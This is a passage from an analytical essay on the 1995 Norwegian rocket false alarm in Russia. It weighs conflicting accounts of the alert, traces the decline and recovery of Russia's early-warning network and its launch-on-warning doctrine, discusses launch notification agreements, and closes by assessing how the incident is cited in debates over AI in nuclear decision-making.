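Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Missiles from American submarines could arrive in about 15 minutes, and Russia might get confirmation from both satellites and radars only ten minutes before impact, which was too little time to rely on. Soviet planners had therefore assumed that an attack would come only during a crisis, after they had dispersed their forces and moved the leaders to bunkers. In ordinary peacetime Russia "cannot and do[es] not" count on launching on warning, he argued, and the decay of the warning network had changed little. In his later paper he cites a Soviet document in which the military expected about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers to survive and to be able to destroy 80 targets in the United States, which was enough for deterrence without a quick launch.

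Podvig and Blair were partly addressing different questions. Podvig's evidence is about how Soviet designers built the system and meant it to work, while Blair's is about the condition of the forces in the 1990s. Blair's figures are from two years after the incident, and his claim about how the General Staff responded to that condition is partly a judgement about its fears. Poverty and exposed missiles might well have made Russia more willing to fire early, but this does not show that it had rewritten its procedures. Neither man offers an order, a log or a duty officer's testimony to show which rule applied on 25 January.

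The answer for 1995 does not depend entirely on who is right about this. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Dvorkin (2015) wrote that Russia and the United States did plan for launch on warning against a massive attack, and that this carried a small risk of a fatal error. But he thought no sensible leader would launch at once on news of one missile or several, so he dismissed the danger of 1995 without relying on Khromov's rule. Russian experts also told Forden and his co-authors that their doctrine required detecting a massive attack, although some Western analysts believed a smaller one would be enough.

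The blinding scenario is the best objection, because in it a massive attack would begin with a single missile. But anyone who believed in it would have expected more missiles to follow, and had good reason to keep watching for them. To launch in those minutes over one rocket heading for the North Pole, the leaders would have had to ignore the satellite data, agree among themselves, send the preliminary command and then fire at a superpower with which Russia was at peace.

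The risk was therefore very small, but Podvig overstated this when he told Russia Matters that he could "see no way" for the incident to have ended in a launch. In 2006 he had written that nothing would prevent Russia from attempting to launch on warning, and that even in peacetime the probability of such an accident was not zero. He had also warned against relying too much on good relations, because a severe enough false alarm can itself change the political context. Dvorkin also doubted that leaders would stay reasonable if they had to decide within minutes during a crisis. Both men's views on this point were close to Blair's.

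### What the nuclear forces did

Accounts conflict on how far Russia's forces went on alert. Blair said that the strategic forces received some orders to increase their combat readiness while the leaders were deliberating. Hoffman wrote of a heightened alert "throughout the Russian strategic forces", citing testimony to Congress and other sources. The testimony was apparently by James Woolsey, a former CIA director, who said in 1996 that the Russians had gone on "some sort of" alert. He then qualified this to "a greater degree of strategic inquisitiveness", which might mean only that officers were asking urgent questions. Woolsey had left the agency about two weeks before the rocket was launched. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes the same cautious words on its web page, but also says there that Russia placed its forces on "high alert".

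The most alarming account is on EUCOM's history page, which says submarine commanders were ordered to enter combat readiness and prepare for nuclear retaliation. The page names no source for this and gets simpler facts wrong, such as when the public learned of the incident. Sokov, by contrast, wrote in 1997 that the alert "reportedly" did not even reach the launch teams at missile bases. According to CR4, an engineering blog, Dvorkin said there had been no preparation for retaliation, "not even in the very nascent form".

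Blair and Sokov may both be right, since a readiness order could have reached the higher headquarters of the missile forces and lapsed before anyone relayed it to the crews. Podvig thinks that the General Staff can probably raise readiness without the preliminary command, so such an order would not by itself have made a launch possible. Devyanin's statement that the system was "now operating in combat mode" does not imply that a launch was imminent either, because in the 2001 handbook the phrase describes the state of the command network. EUCOM's claim about the submarines and Dvorkin's flat denial are harder to reconcile with this account, and neither comes with evidence.

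Blair also noted that Russia did not move its mobile missiles out of their garages or load nuclear warheads onto its bombers. He believed that commanders would have ordered such steps if they had been convinced that a Trident was on its way to Moscow.

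## What the incident shows about warning systems, shared data and automation

On 25 January 1995 the radar at Olenegorsk correctly tracked a real rocket, but the radar crew lacked the information to identify it. This limits the lessons that can be drawn from the case. Better sensors would have produced a sharper image of the object, but the crew still would not have known what it was.

### Missiles that did not exist and a rocket that did

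Unlike the 1995 alarm, which was set off by a real rocket, the best-known Soviet false alarm reported missiles that did not exist. On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer processing data from the Oko warning satellites signalled an American missile launch, and within minutes it had signalled five. According to Podvig, the crew at the satellite control centre south-west of Moscow checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But the picture from the satellite did not confirm a launch, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not launch a surprise attack with so few missiles, and he knew that the system was new. A commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

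The usual protection against such errors is a second sensor that works on a different principle. Barrett's RAND study, *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, explains that warning systems look for events that satellites and radars both detect. Reflected sunlight can fool a satellite, but radar will then find no missiles coming over the horizon. This check would not have cleared up the 1995 alarm, because a second radar would also have detected the rocket, as the one at Pechora apparently did. Chatham House names two satellites, Cosmos-2217 and Cosmos-2261, that were working properly and covering the American missile fields that morning. They could show that nothing had taken off from those fields, but only a notice could have identified the rocket launched from Norway. A notice could not have helped in 1983, because there was no launch.

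Barrett discusses American proposals to put conventional warheads on long-range missiles. Even if Russian radars tracked such a missile correctly, Russian leaders might suspect a trick to set off an electromagnetic pulse. Barrett thinks the same suspicion explains the high-level attention the Norwegian rocket apparently received. Advance notice would help less with these missiles, because a government that wants to surprise its target will not give a day's warning, and Moscow would have less reason to believe what it was told.

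### The decline of the network

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, some of its warning radars were outside Russia. The space writer Anatoly Zak notes that the break-up left potential gaps in Russia's coverage. Russia closed its station at Skrunda in Latvia in 1998 and later gave up the radars in Ukraine, Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan.

The economic crisis of the 1990s also ruled out any new satellite project until the end of the decade, according to Hendrickx's *EKS*, an article on Russia's newer warning satellites. Russia kept the old network going largely with leftover Soviet hardware. The Defence Ministry signed the contract for a replacement in 2002, but the first of the new satellites, called Tundra, did not launch until November 2015. Headlines in the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Blog archive* show that the old network was down to two satellites in April 2007 and that Russia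 had lost them all by February 2015. Russia therefore had no dedicated warning satellites for at least nine months in 2015.

Barrett shows how such decay could lead to disaster. In his scenario, a lone Russian satellite detects flares near the American missile fields, and then orbital debris destroys it. The operators cannot tell whether they have seen a launch or a fire at an oil facility, or whether someone has sabotaged the satellite. With one of their northern radars already failing its tests, they have no way to rule out an attack and very little time.

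He also sets out the general argument as a fault tree, a diagram of what must go wrong before a country launches on a false alarm. In calm times, a moderately serious false alarm must occur, officers must decide to raise it to the highest level, and leaders must decide to fire. In a crisis, lesser alarms can also start the sequence if officers cannot resolve them before the leaders run out of time. Resolving an alarm takes longer when the warning network is thin, so in this model the network's decay matters most in a crisis.

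This is a good argument about later years, but 1995 is weak evidence for it. Russia then had its full set of Oko satellites, the radar worked, and the notice of the launch went missing in an office. The decline also affected how operators responded to alarms. Podvig points out that Soviet operators thought their equipment unreliable and tended to treat odd signals as malfunctions, which made them less likely to act on a false alarm. That habit helps when a fault looks like a missile, but it was less useful in 1995 because the Black Brant was a real rocket and produced a clear radar track.

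By 2026 the radars had largely recovered. *Early warning*, a status page of the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, lists working radars at eleven stations, ten of them in Russia. Modernisation has lagged at some sites, including Olenegorsk, which still uses a Soviet-era Dnepr radar. Its replacement, which the project reported under construction in August 2016, is unfinished.

The condition of the satellites is harder to judge. Three seemed to be working in March 2025, but by the end of the year orbital data suggested that only one still was. A few days later the project acknowledged that it might have been too quick to count the others as lost. The old Oko satellites had to hold precise orbits because they detected missiles against the background of space. The Tundra satellites can apparently look straight down at the Earth, so one that has stopped correcting its orbit may still be working.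 The status page lists four as possibly operational in January 2026. Four are thought to be enough to cover the likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably require ten.

In 1995, satellite evidence that the American missile fields were quiet was the best reason to doubt that the rocket was the start of a larger attack. If an unexplained rocket rose from Andøya today, Russian officers might have less of that evidence.

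### The doctrines of 2020 and 2024

Russia's published nuclear doctrine has moved towards launch on warning. In the 2020 version, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on "receipt of reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies. In 2024 the government added reliable data on a massive launch of other "air and space attack means", such as aircraft and cruise missiles. Podvig notes that the text does not explicitly require the attack to be nuclear.

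Podvig accepts that this wording allows a launch on sensor data alone, but he warns against reading it as a description of what the General Staff would do. A government may publish such a statement to make an attacker less certain, and launch on warning need not be its preferred option, let alone its only one. He also argues that the considerations that led Soviet planners to wait for nuclear explosions before launching still hold, so the basic procedure has probably stayed the same. He infers this from Russia's circumstances, without direct evidence of the present procedure, and says it may differ from the Soviet one in some respects. He is more certain that a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

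A single rocket flying towards the North Pole would meet neither condition, because it would not be attacking Russia or part of a massive launch. But in 1995 the officers needed several minutes to become sure of the rocket's course, and the doctrine does not define how good data must be to count as "reliable".

The political setting has probably changed more than the procedure. Relations between the United States and Russia were fairly friendly in January 1995, but Podvig judged in 2025 that hostility was more intense than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. Officers could dismiss earlier alarms partly because they expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis, and the war in Ukraine is such a crisis. Podvig adds that the danger may also have made both sides more careful, and that there is some evidence of this.

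### Notices, shared data and missiles off alert

The simplest remedy was a better notice. Podvig records that Norway updated its notification procedures after the incident, though he does not describe the changes. The note of December 1994 could have given the rocket's size and peak altitude and asked for a reply. It could not have named the day, but Norway told ships and regional air traffic control on the morning of the launch, and one more call, to the Russian warning centre, would probably have prevented the alarm. Norwegian launches did not keep causing trouble, and in 1999 the Jamestown Foundation used the word "routine" in the heading of its report on another launch.

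The 1988 Soviet-American agreement already provided something close to such a call, but only for long-range ballistic missiles. Each side must give the other at least 24 hours' notice of a launch, with the date, the launch area and the impact area. The messages travel between two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the countries agreed in 1987 to set up in their capitals. If the agreement had covered the Black Brant, the notice would have gone to people who handled launch announcements every day and would have been much less likely to overlook it. When Russia suspended the New START arms treaty in February 2023, it said it would keep observing the 1988 agreement, which does not depend on that treaty. Chatham House found in 2022 that Norway and Russia still had no comparable system between them. Russia has made such an arrangement without the United States, signing a launch notification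 agreement with China in October 2009.

A more ambitious plan was a joint data exchange centre in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would work together and share data from their warning systems. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed on the idea in 1998, and Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed a memorandum in June 2000 to set it up, but it never opened. Had it existed in 1995, the Americans there could have told the Russians that NASA was involved in the flight. They could also have shared satellite data on the oceans, where Russia had no reliable way to rule out a submarine launch. But an attacker would falsify exactly this information, so the centre would help most when the two sides already trusted each other, as they largely did in January 1995.

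The 2002 Hague Code of Conduct is broader but weaker, since it is a political commitment rather than a treaty. Russia, the United States and Norway all subscribed to it. Members agree to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space launch vehicles, giving the vehicle's general class, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. Readers of Norway's 1994 note had to work out the class from coordinates. But the Code does not mention sounding rockets, so on a strict reading it would not have covered the Black Brant either.

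The Code does cover the space launch vehicles that now fly from Andøya, so Norway is expected to announce those flights to the other members in advance. On 5 September 2026, Spectrum, a two-stage rocket from the German company Isar Aerospace, became the first to reach orbit from there, according to ESA's *Isar Aerospace achieves first launch to orbit from continental Europe* (2026). It is 28 metres tall, seven metres taller than the Black Brant XII. If Norway repeated the 1995 experiment, avoiding another alarm would still depend mainly on what notice Norway chose to send and who in Moscow read it.

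In their 1997 article, Blair and his co-authors proposed taking missiles off high alert. If engineers removed warheads or disabled the switches that fire the motors, nobody could launch within ten minutes. The 1995 alarm would still have sounded, but it could not have led to a quick launch by mistake. The main objection is that in a crisis both sides might race to put their missiles back on alert, and the one that finished first would have an advantage. Podvig argued in 2006 that openly verified measures could make matters worse for this reason, and preferred that each side lower its readiness without announcing how.

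Neither country has adopted the proposal for its whole force, and Podvig wrote in 2025 that Russia could still technically launch on warning. The two presidents did take a symbolic step in January 1994, when they agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries. The change took effect that May, so Russia's missiles were officially not aimed at the United States when the alarm sounded eight months later. This offered little protection, because crews could quickly restore the targets.

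### The case in arguments about AI

Writers who oppose handing nuclear decisions to artificial intelligence cite the 1995 incident as a warning. *AI In The Line Of Fire*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, groups it with false alarms in the United States in 1979 and the Soviet Union in 1983 as proof of the "irreplaceable role of human judgment", and suggests that the outcomes might have been tragic had AI been in charge. Celeo Ramirez, in an opinion blog at The Times of Israel, credits "hesitation" over Yeltsin's briefcase with helping to prevent catastrophe, and writes that AI, by contrast, knows "neither fear nor taboo".

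The record only partly supports the claim that human judgment averted a disaster. Ramirez treats the activation of the briefcase as an established fact, which it is not. There is also no good evidence that Yeltsin had any decision to make. Officers did end the alarm, apparently by tracking the rocket until they were sure of its course. But their judgment averted a disaster only if a launch would otherwise have followed, and the command system required several more steps before a launch.

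People also helped to cause the alarm. Norway's note had apparently reached Moscow, but nobody passed it on to the radar crew. According to Devyanin, the designer of the briefcase, the crew and the duty general then sent the alarm upwards partly for fear of blame. Chatham House treats the case as one of human error, because the satellites worked and the operators' first assessment was wrong. This seems hard on the crew, since the warning computers had very probably been programmed to raise an alarm at a track like this one, which makes it difficult to separate human error from machine error.

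Two Soviet cases are better evidence for human judgment. In 1983 Petrov overruled a computer, although Podvig thinks others would probably have recognised the alarm as false without him. In the 1970s a malfunction sent a false alert order to about thirty command centres. Only one obeyed it, and officers at all the others realised it was a mistake.

*AI In The Line Of Fire* also argues that the warning systems of those years suffered from limited computing power, and that modern AI would probably reduce the risk of miscalculation but not remove it. The article ends with a fictional crisis in which an AI adviser compares a missile launch with events in 1983, 1995 and 2022, rates it 72 per cent likely to be a failed test, and recommends waiting. The article does not explain how a system could derive such a percentage from so few cases.

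Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, uses an example from 1983, but her points about AI also apply to the 1995 incident. AI might spot patterns sooner and so give leaders more time. But there is very little data from nuclear crises to train it on, and a system trained on other situations may misread the signals in a real nuclear crisis.

More time would have been useful in 1995. A program that quickly calculated where the coasting rocket would land could have shortened the alarm, though ordinary radar software can do that without AI. Identifying the rocket was harder. A program trained on Andøya's 600 earlier launches would have found the rocket abnormally large, and one trained on Tridents would have found a close match. Either result might have made the officers more confident in the wrong answer. The launch site was a better clue, since the duty officer reported a missile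 rising from Norwegian territory and Tridents are launched from submarines. But the radar first detected the rocket well after lift-off and may not have located the launch site precisely.

Software could also have compared the track with a file of announced launches. Norway's note gave a launcher position, a daily launch window and a predicted impact point far to the north, which was enough for the comparison. But someone would first have had to enter the note in the file, and it apparently never reached the people who would have done so. Automated sorting of diplomatic mail might therefore have been more useful than a better classifier at the radar.
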